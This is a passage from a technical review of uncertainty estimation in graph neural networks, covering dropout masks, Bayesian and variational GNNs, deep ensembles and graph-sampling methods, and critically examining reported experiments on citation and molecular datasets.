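GNN papers often use the dropout rate that gives the best accuracy. Fang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) tried rates from 0.05 to 0.95 in *DropMessage*. For a GCN on Cora, the best rate was 0.90 for classifying papers and 0.20 for predicting missing links. For the same weights and inputs, the variance at 0.90 is 36 times the variance at 0.20. So there is no universal threshold for high variance, and a threshold chosen for one network may be useless for another.

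### Separate and shared masks

A GNN's prediction for a node combines the features of several nodes, so its variance depends on whether those nodes share a dropout mask. In an ordinary network, sharing a mask between inputs does not affect the variance of any one prediction, because each prediction uses a single input.

Suppose a node averages the messages from d neighbours. Each neighbour has inputs (1, 1), and the unit above computes its message with weights 2 and −1 and a drop rate of 0.5. If each neighbour has its own mask, the messages are independent with variance 5 each, so their average has variance 5/d, or 1.25 with four neighbours. If all the neighbours share one mask, their messages are always identical and the variance of the average stays at 5. The mean is 1 in both cases.

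The choice of mask alone can therefore change how a node's degree (its number of links) affects its reported uncertainty. Two GNNs with the same weights, drop rate and average prediction but different masks could rank a well-connected paper and an isolated one differently by uncertainty.

The usual implementation drops individual entries of the feature table H, so each node gets its own mask. A mask shared by all nodes is closer to the Bayesian method, in which each sample is one set of weights for the entire graph. Separate masks lower the variance of well-connected nodes. This is arguably appropriate when several neighbours supply more evidence than one can, but the variance falls just as much when the neighbours are exact copies of one another and add none.

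The variance also does not depend on whether the neighbours agree. The formula contains only squares, so in this linear unit a misleading neighbour reduces the variance as much as a helpful one with features of the same size. An attacker who adds false links to a node may therefore lower its variance just by raising its degree.

These figures assume that the GNN averages the messages from a node's neighbours. If it sums them instead, the mean with four neighbours is 4, and the variance is 20 with separate masks and 80 with a shared one. The GCN's normalization behaves like an average when linked nodes have the same number of links, and differs somewhat otherwise.

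Luo, Wu and Zhu (2025) describe the same structure in training in *Beyond Random Masking*. Dropping entries of H removes a different set of nodes for each feature, so each feature is passed along its own random subgraph. They also find that dropout's effect on training depends on node degree. They argue that its main benefit in GCNs is to reduce over-smoothing, the tendency of node representations to become indistinguishable after many rounds of message passing.

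### Dropping nodes and edges

Dropout can also remove larger pieces of a graph. A node mask removes all of a node's features at once, and an edge mask removes an edge so that no message passes along it. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2019) introduced the best-known version of edge masking, DropEdge, to make deep GCNs easier to train. At each pass through the training data, DropEdge randomly deletes a fraction of the edges and recalculates A from those that remain. All layers can use the same reduced graph, or each layer can have its own.

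Rong and colleagues switch DropEdge off for testing, so their method gives one prediction per node and no variance. Keeping it on makes the method similar to Monte Carlo dropout, except that the randomness is in the links rather than the weights. The method still starts from the observed graph and doesn't model how that graph arose.

The table below gives the variance of the averaged message for the same weights, inputs and drop rate as before.

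| Each random draw removes | One neighbour | Four neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, for all nodes at once | 5 | 5 |
| One feature of one node | 5 | 1.25 |
| One whole node | 1 | 0.25 |
| One edge, without recalculating A | 1 | 0.25 |

Removing a whole node or edge gives less variance here than masking features separately, because the contributions of the two features, 2 and −1, partly cancel and are removed together. With weights of 2 and 1, the contributions would add, and the variance for one neighbour would be 9 with a node mask but still 5 with a feature mask. So neither kind of mask always gives the larger variance.

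The result changes again if A is recalculated after masking, so that a node averages over whichever neighbours remain. If all its neighbours are alike, the average is the same whichever ones the mask removes. The variance is then zero, however little the training data determine the weights. Edge masks of this kind measure how much a prediction depends on particular neighbours, which is useful but is not uncertainty about the weights.

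Fang and colleagues compared the masks by calculating the variance of the sum of all messages in a graph where every node has d neighbours and c features. Their own method makes a separate draw for every feature of every message. Compared with that method, the variance is d times as large for feature masks, 2c times for edge masks and cd times for node masks. They count low variance as an advantage because it makes training more stable, but it is not in itself an advantage for measuring uncertainty.

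Edge dropout is especially likely to block information from distant nodes. If each layer independently drops half of the edges, a message whose only route crosses four edges arrives in about 6% of passes. Singh (2025), in *Effects of Dropout on Performance in Long-Range Graph Learning Tasks*, found that existing methods for dropping edges and features have limitations on tasks that depend on distant information.

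### Adaptive connection sampling

*Bayesian Graph Neural Networks with Adaptive Connection Sampling* (Hasanzadeh, Hajiramezanali et al., 2020) combines these masks in one method, Graph DropConnect, and gives it a Bayesian interpretation. The method can draw a separate mask for each channel (a column of the feature table) on each edge. It becomes DropEdge when all channels on an edge share a draw, and ordinary dropout when all edges from a node share a draw for each channel.

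The Bayesian interpretation comes from moving the mask from the message to the weights. Leaving out the normalization, node v's new representation is

h′ᵥ = σ( Σᵤ hᵤ diag(zᵥᵤ) W )

where the sum runs over v and its neighbours u, and diag(zᵥᵤ) is a table with the mask for that edge on its diagonal. Multiplying the mask and the weights first gives Wᵥᵤ = diag(zᵥᵤ) W, which is W with some of its rows set to zero. Each edge then has its own random weight matrix, and training with masks approximates a posterior over all of these matrices together.

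In each layer of this model, every edge has its own random weight matrix, derived from a shared learned W, whereas the Bayesian integral applies a single uncertain W to every edge. Averaging over neighbours therefore reduces the model's variance. Hasanzadeh and colleagues also conclude that any GNN that samples neighbours by random walks approximates a Bayesian GNN if it averages its outputs over many samples. So many models fit this description that fitting it is weak evidence of good uncertainty estimates.

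The method of Hasanzadeh and colleagues also learns the drop rates. In the simplest version, the objective pushes the rates towards 0.5, as in *Concrete Dropout*. They consider this undesirable in some cases, so they give each layer's rate its own prior and learn an approximate posterior for it. To get gradients, they either replace the masks with continuous values, which introduces a bias, or use an unbiased estimator that needs two passes through the network.

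With a separate draw for each combination of 5,429 edges, 1,433 input features and 128 output features, the first layer of their network for Cora would need about a billion random numbers per pass. Instead, they use one draw per edge for a whole block of features, with one block in the first layer and two in later layers. Their first layer therefore drops whole edges, much as DropEdge does.

Learning the rates improved accuracy, especially in deeper networks. With four layers on Cora, accuracy was 78.2% with ordinary dropout, 73.4% with DropEdge, 79.2% with both, and 82.2% with their method. On Citeseer, another citation network, four-layer accuracy was 64.4% with dropout and 70.0% with their method. DropEdge with learned rates reached 80.4% on Cora and 68.6% on Citeseer, so it accounts for much of the improvement.

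To test the uncertainty estimates, they labelled each prediction "certain" if its entropy was below a threshold and "uncertain" otherwise. Their score, PAvPU (patch accuracy versus patch uncertainty), is the share of predictions that are either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain. For example, if 75 of 100 predictions are correct and certain and 10 are wrong and uncertain, the score is 85%. They compared four-layer networks with 20 samples per node and thresholds from 0.5 to 1 times the maximum uncertainty. Their method scored higher than Monte Carlo dropout at every threshold, and the trend was the same with other random starting weights. They published the scores only as a curve.

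This is weaker evidence for better uncertainty estimates than it seems. At a threshold of 1, every prediction counts as certain, so PAvPU equals accuracy. Their method was already 4 points more accurate than dropout on Cora and almost 6 points more accurate on Citeseer, so it would score higher at that threshold even if its uncertainty estimates were no better. They also used the entropy of the predictive mean, which measures total uncertainty, so the experiment doesn't show whether prediction variance identifies errors.

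### Spread and error in practice

A small spread does not imply a small error. *Edge-Aware Graph Attention Model for Structural Optimization of High Entropy Carbides* (2025) describes a GNN that predicts the positions of atoms in a material. With 30 dropout passes, the uncertainty was between 0.005 and 0.006 ångström in every direction, which the paper interprets as a sign of confident and reliable predictions. The average error on the test set was 0.09 ångström, at least 15 times as large. (The paper describes its measure as a variance but gives it in units of length. If the values are really in square ångströms, the spread is 0.07 to 0.08 ångström, close to the average error.)

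*Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) tested Monte Carlo dropout on artificial, non-graph data. Dropout's uncertainty was more uniform across the input space than that of a Gaussian process or a Bayesian neural network. This is a serious weakness in a warning signal, which has to be higher for some inputs than for others. The paper advises strong caution in interpreting dropout's uncertainty estimates.

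Training with dropout can improve accuracy on damaged graphs even without averaging over masks. Fang and colleagues, who treat random dropping purely as a training technique, added random edges to citation networks, up to 30% of the original number. With 30% added, a GCN trained with dropout had an accuracy of 76.8% on Cora, against 75.4% without dropout, and 74.1% on PubMed, a network of medical papers, against 72.1%. Before any edges were added, the advantage from dropout was 2.5 points on Cora and 0.2 on PubMed, so it shrank on Cora and grew on PubMed. A fair test of Monte Carlo averaging must therefore compare it with the same trained network with dropout switched off, since comparing it with a network trained without dropout would make the averaging look better than it is.

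## Variational weights, Bayesian output layers and ensembles

In Monte Carlo dropout, a single drop rate sets the scale of the prediction variance, whereas a network with variational weights learns a separate spread for each weight. A Bayesian output layer learns these spreads only for the last layer, and a deep ensemble compares the predictions of several separately trained networks.

### A Gaussian for every weight

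The standard method for variational weights is Bayes by Backprop, from *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015). It replaces each weight with a Gaussian, so training adjusts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ instead of a single number. The standard deviation has to stay positive. *BBQ-Networks* (2016), which uses the method in dialogue systems, therefore stores an unrestricted number ρ and calculates σ = log(1 + exp(ρ)). To sample a weight, the program draws ε from a standard normal distribution and computes

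w = μ + σε

Because ε does not depend on μ or σ, ordinary gradient-based training can adjust both.

Together the Gaussians form an approximation, q, to the posterior. Training should minimize the KL divergence between q and the posterior, but nobody can compute the posterior. The following identity gets around the problem:

log p(D) = E_q[log p(D | W)] − KL(q ‖ p(W)) + KL(q ‖ p(W | D))

The left side does not depend on q, so any increase in the sum of the first two terms on the right lowers the third by the same amount. This sum is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). It is a lower bound on the log evidence, log p(D), because a KL divergence is never negative.

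The first term is the average log probability that sampled weights give to the training labels. It favours a small σ for any weight that matters to the fit, since a large σ would produce many samples that fit badly. The second term is a penalty for departing from the prior. For one weight with a standard normal prior, the penalty is

½(μ² + σ² − 1) − log σ

*Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) points out that the μ² part is a form of weight decay. The σ part is lowest at σ = 1 and grows without limit as σ approaches zero. A weight that the labels do not constrain therefore returns to the prior, with μ = 0 and σ = 1.

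In the earlier one-weight model, with a standard normal prior and noise variance of 1, maximizing the ELBO after n observations gives σ² = 1/(n + 1). This is the exact posterior variance, and unlike the dropout variance, it shrinks as n grows.

With more weights, the match usually breaks down. Bayes by Backprop normally draws every weight independently (the mean-field approximation), whereas the true posterior can link them. Suppose two words always occur together in 99 labelled papers, and a linear model with the same prior and noise adds one weight for each word present. The labels determine the sum of the two weights but not how it is divided between them. For a new paper with both words, like those in the training set, the exact variance is 0.010, and the best independent Gaussians give 0.020, which is twice as large. For a paper with only the first word, a case absent from the training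 set, the exact variance is 0.50, but the approximation gives 0.01, which is fifty times too small. Message passing probably makes such cases more common, because averaging over neighbours makes the features in a neighbourhood more correlated.

Each pass uses one draw of the weights for the whole graph, so the variance at a node does not fall just because the node has many identical neighbours. The same is true of a shared dropout mask.

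The method doubles the number of values to learn, and the random draws make training noisier. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy had to shrink the hidden layers to train a GCN this way (*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, 2026).

### Random layer outputs instead of random weights

*Variational Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* keeps the weights fixed and makes the output of each layer random. Each layer consists of two graph convolutions with separate weight matrices. Leaving out the non-linear functions, they compute

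M = A H W_μ and V = A H W_σ

M and V contain a mean and a variance for every feature of every node. The layer samples its output from Gaussians with these means and variances and passes it to the next layer.

Oleksiienko, Tran and Iosifidis (2022) introduced the method in *Variational Neural Networks* and train with the usual loss for the task. This loss has no KL term, so nothing in it prevents the noise from shrinking towards zero if that improves the fit. Oleksiienko and colleagues justify the method as Bayesian by treating the noise as random hyperparameters with a standard normal distribution. However, that distribution is the same before and after training, so the labels can affect the spread only through the learned weights. The same objection applies to dropout with a fixed rate. Each node also has its own noise, which partly averages out when the next layer combines many neighbours.

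Oleksiienko and colleagues compared uncertainty estimates from several methods on artificial regression problems without graphs, using a Gaussian process as the ideal. Their own method came closer to the Gaussian process than Monte Carlo dropout or Bayes by Backprop did, but ensembles came closer still. As the number of input dimensions grew from 10 to 1,000, dropout and Bayes by Backprop got worse, while the other methods improved.

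The graph version has weaker support as a measure of uncertainty, because its experiments measure only classification performance. In one, GNNs predicted the trades of Finnish investors from their social links to other company insiders. The random versions performed better than the ordinary ones, especially when they started from a trained network.

In one further test, the researchers used the variance to filter the network's learned attention values, which set how much each link counts. They replaced values whose variance was large relative to their mean. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.635 to 0.637 when they trained a model with this filter, but fell to 0.632 when they added the filter to an existing model. These changes are too small to show that the variance identified unreliable links.

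### Bayesian output layers

A GNN with a Bayesian output layer has a single value for every weight except those in the last layer. The earlier layers compute a feature vector φ for each node or molecule, and a final linear layer multiplies it by random weights w. If w has covariance matrix C and the noise in the labels has variance s², the variance of the predicted label is

φᵀ C φ + s²

The first part is epistemic and the second aleatoric. When the weights are independent, the epistemic part simplifies to

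Σᵢ φᵢ² σᵢ²

This resembles the dropout variance of a single linear unit, except that training sets a separate σᵢ for each weight. For regression, one pass through the network gives the exact variance. Classification usually requires sampling because of the softmax, but all the samples can reuse the same φ.

The main weakness is that the formula treats φ as certain. If the GNN gives an unfamiliar molecule the same features as a familiar one, both get the same variance.

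A false link can raise or lower a node's epistemic variance, depending on which features it changes and how uncertain their weights are. In the earlier example, the link to S changed P's features from (0.67, 0.33) to (0.54, 0.64). If both output weights have a posterior variance of 1, P's epistemic variance rises from 0.56 to 0.70. If the weight for "gene" has a variance of only 0.1, P's epistemic variance falls from 0.46 to 0.33. Neither change depends on whether the prediction for P is now wrong.

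### Lower uncertainty from a wider posterior

In *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) studied Bayesian output layers on six molecular properties, such as boiling point and melting point. Their GNN has five message-passing layers and summarizes each molecule in 64 features. They first trained an ordinary GNN, then continued training it together with the Gaussian output weights by maximizing the ELBO. The feature extractor's weights are therefore deterministic but still updated in the second stage.

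Their main example is the partition coefficient, which measures how a compound divides between octanol and water. They varied the amount of training data and repeated each setting 30 times. As the training set grew, prediction error and predictive uncertainty fell, but the posterior over the output weights became wider. Its average standard deviation rose from 0.05 with 1% of the training data to 0.11 with 20%. The other five properties showed the same pattern.

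Choi and colleagues explain this by alignment between the features and the posterior. The variance depends on the products φᵢ²σᵢ², so a large σᵢ does little harm if φᵢ is close to zero. An example with two features shows how the two kinds of uncertainty can move in opposite directions:

| Features | Standard deviations of the weights | Average standard deviation | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
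| 1, 1 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 3, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.9 | 0.475 | 0.03 |

In the second row, the weights are on average more than twice as uncertain, but the prediction depends mostly on the weight with the small standard deviation.

They measure alignment with the score

1 − Σᵢ|φᵢ|σᵢ / (Σᵢ|φᵢ| × Σᵢσᵢ)

The score is 0.50 for the first row and 0.92 for the second. In their experiments it rose with the amount of training data.

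Some alignment follows from the ELBO itself. For fixed features and a standard normal prior, the best variance for weight i is

σᵢ² = 1 / (1 + Σₙ φₙᵢ² / s²)

where the sum runs over the training molecules. A feature with large values automatically gets a small σᵢ, and an unused feature returns to σᵢ = 1. More data can only lower σᵢ if the features stay the same, so the widening probably comes from changes in the features during training. Choi and colleagues also suggest that features and posterior adapt to each other, but they say that their observation does not establish why the posterior widens.

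The average width of the posterior is hard to interpret because doubling a feature and halving the mean and standard deviation of its weight leaves every prediction unchanged. This may be why loosening the KL penalty made the posterior narrower but hardly changed the predictive uncertainty.

To test whether alignment matters, they added penalties that disrupt it. Uncertainty rose, but accuracy fell, and the penalties also changed the size and sparsity of the features. They therefore interpret the result as support for a causal role for alignment, not as proof that alignment alone controls uncertainty. In another test, a very narrow prior reduced posterior variance but increased both prediction error and predictive uncertainty.

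Their training method, Alignment-Guided Learning, adds a reward for a high alignment score to the ELBO. On the partition coefficient, it lowered predictive uncertainty without changing the prediction error. Uncertainty also followed the density of the data more closely, and maps of the features showed higher uncertainty in sparse regions. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was largely unchanged but got slightly worse for some of the other properties.

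This helps a chemist who wants to know which molecules have few similar examples in the training data, but it is weaker evidence that variance identifies errors. The density estimate uses the model's own features, so it misses whatever those features fail to capture, and Choi and colleagues note that low density does not necessarily mean a large error.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of M networks with the same architecture, each trained separately on the same data from different random initial weights. The predictive mean is the average of their outputs, and the prediction variance measures how much those outputs differ. In regression, each network usually also predicts a noise variance, and the average of these variances is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty.

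Most ensembles have only five or ten members because each member requires a full training run. By the earlier formula for roughly Gaussian predictions, the variance estimated from five members has a relative standard error of 71%. Reducing this error means training more members, whereas a dropout model needs only more forward passes.

The argument for training several networks separately is that they may differ more than samples around one solution. A network's loss has many separate low regions, or basins. According to Oleksiienko and colleagues, networks sampled from one basin can be so similar that they are effectively copies of one model. Networks with different starting weights have a better chance of reaching different basins. Oleksiienko and colleagues use this to explain why ensembles did better than their own method on the artificial regression problems.

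Networks with different weights can still make the same predictions. For example, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections reorders the weights without changing the function the network computes.

Researchers disagree about whether ensembles are Bayesian. Oleksiienko and colleagues regard an ensemble as a Bayesian network with a categorical weight distribution, which picks one of M trained sets of weights at random. Vieira and colleagues call ensembles non-Bayesian, as do Choi and colleagues.

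The categorical form does not show whether an ensemble approximates the posterior, because any finite sample of weights has this form, including samples from the exact posterior. That depends on whether training reaches different solutions in proportion to their posterior probability, which nothing in the algorithm ensures. In the one-weight model with weight decay, every member would converge to the same value, so the ensemble variance would be zero, although the exact variance is not. A neural network has many solutions, so its ensemble variance need not be zero, but it still depends on the starting weights and the training procedure.

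### Why GNNs in an ensemble agree

Vieira and colleagues tested ensembles of five GNNs on eight datasets and found that the members' predictions barely differed. They measured the benefit by comparing the likelihood that an ensemble and a single network assigned to the correct test labels. In the standard studies, mostly of image models, ensembles raise this likelihood by about 20%. For classification on graphs, the improvement was below 1%. For regression, it was typically about 5% and at most about 14%. Ensembles of ten gave nearly the same results.

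Even these gains came mostly from better average predictions. On two regression datasets, keeping the ensemble's mean but replacing its variance with that of a randomly chosen member hardly changed the score. Averaging the members' weights into one network generally gave worse results than a single member. This suggests the members had different weights but computed nearly the same function.

Their most striking failure is on traffic speeds in a road network called PEMS. The table reports the average negative log-likelihood, which penalizes both wrong predictions and false confidence, so lower is better.

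| Method | Score | Typical error in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction everywhere | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| Single GCN | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five GCNs | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| GCN with variational weights | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The three GCN methods predicted speeds about equally well, so their scores differ mainly because of their uncertainty estimates. The ensemble's uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes peaked at roads whose speeds were in the training data. Samples around one solution did better here than separately trained networks, the opposite of what one would expect from the argument about basins. However, the comparison used only one dataset, and the variational GCN had smaller hidden layers.

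Vieira and colleagues attribute the members' agreement to message passing. All members fit the labelled nodes, so they agree there. Message passing makes predictions change gradually along links, so the members cannot differ much at nearby nodes either.

To make this precise, they use the Dirichlet energy, which in its simplest form adds up the squared difference in prediction across every link. The average energy of the members equals the energy of their mean prediction plus the average energy of their deviations from it. The mean has to fit the labels, which takes at least some minimum energy E_min. If the members' average energy is at most ρ, their deviations can have at most ρ − E_min. When every member fits the labels exactly, this gives

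total variance ≤ (ρ − E_min) / λ

where λ is smaller if some nodes have poor connections to labelled ones.

Let B be the spare energy, ρ − E_min. If a node's only two neighbours are labelled, a deviation of d at that node uses 2d² of energy, so its variance is at most B/2. If a node is at the end of a chain, four links from the nearest label, the deviation can build up in four equal steps. It then uses only d²/4, so the variance is at most 4B, eight times as high. Low variance near a labelled node can therefore result from smoothing alone, even if the prediction there is wrong.

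The bound should be looser when linked nodes often belong to different classes, since a good model's predictions must then change sharply across links. The regression dataset with the largest ensemble gain was of this kind, which fits this expectation. The bound applies to any source of random weights that meets its assumptions, so it does not explain the difference between the ensemble and the variational GCN on PEMS.

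Ensembles are not useless on graphs. In Tolloso and Bacciu's tests on unfamiliar classes, an ordinary ensemble was the strongest of the existing methods.

### Sampling how far messages travel

*Bayesian Neighborhood Adaptation for Graph Neural Networks* applies variational inference to the distance over which a GNN collects information. Each layer has a random mask z that selects which of its output features to use:

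H′ = σ(A H W) ⊗ z + H

Here σ is again the non-linear function, and ⊗ multiplies the output by the mask entry by entry. If the mask is all zeros, the layer leaves H unchanged. The probability of keeping a feature at layer l is π_l = ν₁ × ν₂ × … × ν_l, where each ν is a random number between 0 and 1, so π_l cannot increase with distance. Each weight in W has a single value. Training maximizes an ELBO with one KL term for the ν values and another for the masks.

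On PubMed, the network's reach grew from four links to six during training. Adjusting the reach during training in principle saves the user from training a separate network for every possible depth. But the prior on ν still needs tuning. Accuracy on Cora ranged from 80.2% to 86.8% depending on the prior's settings, and larger graphs needed different settings from smaller ones.

The study compares this method with ensembles of ten GNNs by expected calibration error. This measure groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, so zero is best.

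| Graph | Single GCN | Ensemble of 10 GCNs | GCN with neighbourhood adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Citeseer | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| PubMed | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Chameleon | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Cornell | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Texas | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| Wisconsin | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

Neighbourhood adaptation had a lower error than the ensemble on four graphs and a higher error on three. The paper calls those three results comparable to the ensemble's, although the errors on Cora and PubMed were twice as large. The improvement on Cornell is doubtful because the difference is within the variation between runs and the single GCN did better than both methods. Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin also have only about 40 to 50 test nodes each. With a more elaborate GNN called ACM-GCN+, neighbourhood adaptation had a lower error than the ensemble on all seven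 graphs, for example 0.09 against 0.17 on Cora.

Calibration error depends only on the predictive mean, so it is little help in judging prediction variance. A model can even have zero calibration error without distinguishing between nodes. In one of Vieira and colleagues' classification datasets, predicting the same class probabilities for every node gave a calibration error of 0.000, compared with 0.077 for the ensemble.

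The method takes less time to train than an ensemble of ten GCNs. With five samples per training step, 100 passes through a citation graph of 169,343 papers took 29.2 seconds, compared with 5.6 seconds for an ordinary GCN with similar connections between layers. Ten such GCNs would take 56 seconds. On Cora, the times were 1.14 seconds for the method and 0.35 seconds for the single GCN. Using only one sample per step would save time, but it lowered accuracy on Cora from 86.8% to 81.8%.

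### Costs and blind spots

The table compares the methods with a single ordinary GNN. T is the number of sampled predictions, and M is the number of networks in an ensemble.

| Method | What varies | Training cost | Prediction cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | Which features, nodes or links the network drops | One ordinary run | T passes | The drop rate and type of mask largely set the variance |
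| Variational weights | Every weight, usually independently | One run with twice as many values to learn | T passes | Unfamiliar combinations of features that always occurred together in training |
| Random layer outputs | The output of each layer | One run with two weight matrices per layer | T passes | No KL term prevents the noise from shrinking |
| Bayesian output layer | Only the last layer's weights | Slightly more than one run, plus any pretraining | One pass for regression; T cheap draws for classification | Errors in the features |
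| Deep ensemble | The starting weights, and so the trained network | M runs | M passes | Errors that all members share, which smoothing can hide |
| Neighbourhood adaptation | Which features each layer passes on | About 3 to 5 times one run with five samples per step | T passes | Uncertainty about the weights |

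## Sampling the graph as well as the weights

Sampling only the weights cannot capture uncertainty about the graph's edges, because every sampled network passes messages along the same edges. If one of those edges is false, every sample still passes messages along it.

Sampling the graph can change both the averaged prediction and its variance, as the earlier example of paper P and its false link to S shows. With the link in place, sampled weights of 3, 6 and 9 gave probabilities of 42%, 35% and 28% for the correct topic, with a variance of only 0.003. Suppose the model also makes predictions without the link and treats the two graphs as equally likely. Without the link, the same weights give 73%, 88% and 95%. The mean of all six predictions is 60%, so the averaged answer is correct again, and their variance is 0.069. By the law of total variance, 0.063 of that comes from the difference between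 the two graphs and only 0.006 from the weights.

This works only because the model assigns a substantial probability to the graph without the link. Methods that sample graphs differ mainly in how they obtain these probabilities.

### A block model of citations

Zhang and colleagues treat the observed graph, G_obs, as one random draw from a family of graphs with parameters λ. To predict labels y from the features X and the training labels Y, they average over weights, graphs and parameters:

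p(y | Y, X, G_obs) = ∫ p(y | W, G, X) p(W | Y, X, G) p(G | λ) p(λ | G_obs) dW dG dλ

From right to left, the observed graph determines which parameters are plausible, and the parameters generate a graph G. The training labels then determine the weights of a GCN on G, and the GCN makes the prediction.

The family of graphs is a stochastic block model, in which nodes belong to communities and link mostly within them. Each topic has one community, and each paper has a membership probability for every community. To decide whether to link two papers, the model draws a community for each. If both draws give community k, it links them with probability β_k, and otherwise with a small probability δ.

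For example, two papers that each belong 90% to theory and 10% to neural networks draw the same community 82% of the time. If β is 0.01 for both communities and δ is 0.0001, the probability of a link is 0.8%. If the second paper instead belongs 10% to theory and 90% to neural networks, the probability is 0.2%. Such low values are realistic, since only about one in 675 pairs of Cora papers has a link.

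However, the observed links affect a sampled graph only through λ. With the values above, a real citation between the two theory papers would reappear in under 1% of the sampled graphs, no more often than a nonexistent citation between two papers with the same memberships would appear. The model therefore replaces whole neighbourhoods instead of assigning uncertainty to particular links.

The algorithm works as follows:

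1. Train an ordinary GCN on the observed graph and use its class probabilities as starting values for the memberships.
2. Fit the memberships and the link probabilities to the observed graph.
3. Sample a graph from the fitted model.
4. Train a GCN with dropout on the sampled graph, and draw several sets of weights by Monte Carlo dropout.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 and average all the predictions.

Step 2 keeps only the most probable λ, so the method ignores uncertainty about λ. Zhang and colleagues explain that sampling λ as well can produce graphs very different from the observed one.

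To check the fitted model, they looked at the 50 Cora citations to which it gave the lowest probabilities. Of these, 39 joined papers on different topics or involved a paper with fewer than two links. Of the 200 missing links to which it gave the highest probabilities, 177 would have joined papers on the same topic. This shows that the model has learned homophily, but a citation between papers on different topics can be genuine.

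On undamaged graphs, the method helped most when labels were scarce. With five labels per topic and random choices of training papers, accuracy rose from 70.0% to 74.6% on Cora and from 58.5% to 63.0% on Citeseer. With 20 labels, the gain on Cora was only 0.4 points. On PubMed, accuracy rose by 0.5 points with five labels but fell from 77.5% to 76.0% with 20. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the block model fitting PubMed poorly, because PubMed has few links within each topic and very uneven link counts.

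### A random attack on 40 papers

To test robustness, Zhang and colleagues attacked one paper at a time. For a paper with d links, they replaced d/2 + 1 of them with links to randomly chosen papers on other topics. A paper with four links thus kept only one of them, and a paper with two links kept none. They made these changes before training, so this was a poisoning attack. They generated five altered graphs for each target.

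Each method's 40 targets were test papers that it had classified correctly. Ten had the largest margins and ten had the smallest, where the margin is the probability of the correct topic minus the highest probability of any other topic. The other 20 were chosen at random from the papers that both methods had classified correctly.

| Graph | Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Margin before | Margin after |
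|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 85.55% | 55.50% | 0.557 | 0.152 |
| Cora | Bayesian GCN | 86.50% | 69.50% | 0.616 | 0.387 |
| Citeseer | GCN | 88.5% | 43.0% | 0.448 | 0.014 |
| Citeseer | Bayesian GCN | 87.0% | 66.5% | 0.507 | 0.335 |

Accuracy before the attack is below 100% because they chose the targets in one set of training runs and measured accuracy in another. (Five runs for each of 40 targets give 200 outcomes, so 85.55% is probably a misprint for 85.5%.)

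The Bayesian GCN lost 17 points on Cora and 20.5 on Citeseer, compared with about 30 and 45.5 for the ordinary GCN. These results are evidence only about random changes, whereas Nettack searches for the most harmful links. An attacker who knew about the block model could choose links that distort the memberships.

The two methods also had partly different targets, and only 20 papers are certain to be in both sets. If the methods did equally well on those 20, their results on the other 20 would have to differ by 28 points on Cora and 47 on Citeseer to produce the gaps after the attack. The choice of targets may have inflated the advantage, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

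A more serious problem is that the experiment cannot show which part of the method helped. The Bayesian GCN averages over dropout masks, trains on resampled graphs and combines several trained networks. Zhang and colleagues did not test dropout averaging on the attacked graph, which would have isolated the effect of sampling the weights, or single GCNs trained on sampled graphs, which would have isolated the effect of resampling. Resampling probably accounts for most of the improvement, because a sampled graph contains hardly any of the false links, although those links still influence the target's memberships.

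Finally, they did not report the prediction variance of the attacked papers. The experiment supports a claim about the predictive mean under random damage, but it does not show whether the variance would have served as a warning.

### Inferring the graph from features and labels

In the formula of Zhang and colleagues, the distribution over graphs depends on neither the features nor the labels. Pal, Regol and Coates (2019), in *Bayesian Graph Convolutional Neural Networks Using Non-Parametric Graph Learning*, call this a significant drawback. (The algorithm does use both indirectly, through the GCN that supplies the starting memberships.)

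Their alternative starts from a distance Z_ij between every two nodes. It is large if the nodes have different learned representations or if their neighbourhoods have different predicted topics. They then choose the link weights A_ij that minimize

Σ A_ij Z_ij − α Σᵢ log(dᵢ) + β Σ A_ij²

where dᵢ is the total weight of node i's links. The first term makes links between dissimilar nodes costly, the second prevents isolated nodes, and the third keeps the weights low.

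The result is the single most probable graph. Pal and colleagues wanted to sample many graphs, but found this too difficult because the number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of nodes. With only one graph, dropout is the only source of randomness, so the variance again doesn't measure uncertainty about the edges, even though the edges have changed.

A better graph can still improve accuracy. *Non-Parametric Graph Learning for Bayesian Graph Neural Networks* (Pal, Malekmohammadi and colleagues, 2020) reports 77.6% on PubMed with 20 labels per topic, compared with 76.0% for the block model and 77.5% for an ordinary GCN. This fits the explanation that the block model caused the weak PubMed result.

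The formulas also differ in which graph the network uses for prediction. Zhang and colleagues predict on the sampled graph, whereas Pal and colleagues train on the inferred graph but predict on the observed one. With Pal and colleagues' formula, a false link to a test paper therefore still passes a message to that paper during prediction.

Regol, Pal and colleagues (2022), in *Node Copying*, return to sampling with a much simpler model. It replaces each node's neighbours with those of a random node that has the same predicted topic. They compared several graph models inside the Bayesian GCN on Cora:

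| Graph model | Accuracy, 5 labels per topic | Accuracy, 20 labels per topic | Time for one run (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block model | 74.6% | 80.2% | 512 |
| Node copying | 73.8% | 80.3% | 30 |
| Graph autoencoder (VGAE) | 68.3% | 78.2% | 33 |
| Adversarially trained generator (NetGAN) | 71.0% | 80.0% | 86,573 |

An ordinary GCN scored 70.0% and 79.8% in the same paper, so sampling from a poor graph model can be worse than using the observed graph.

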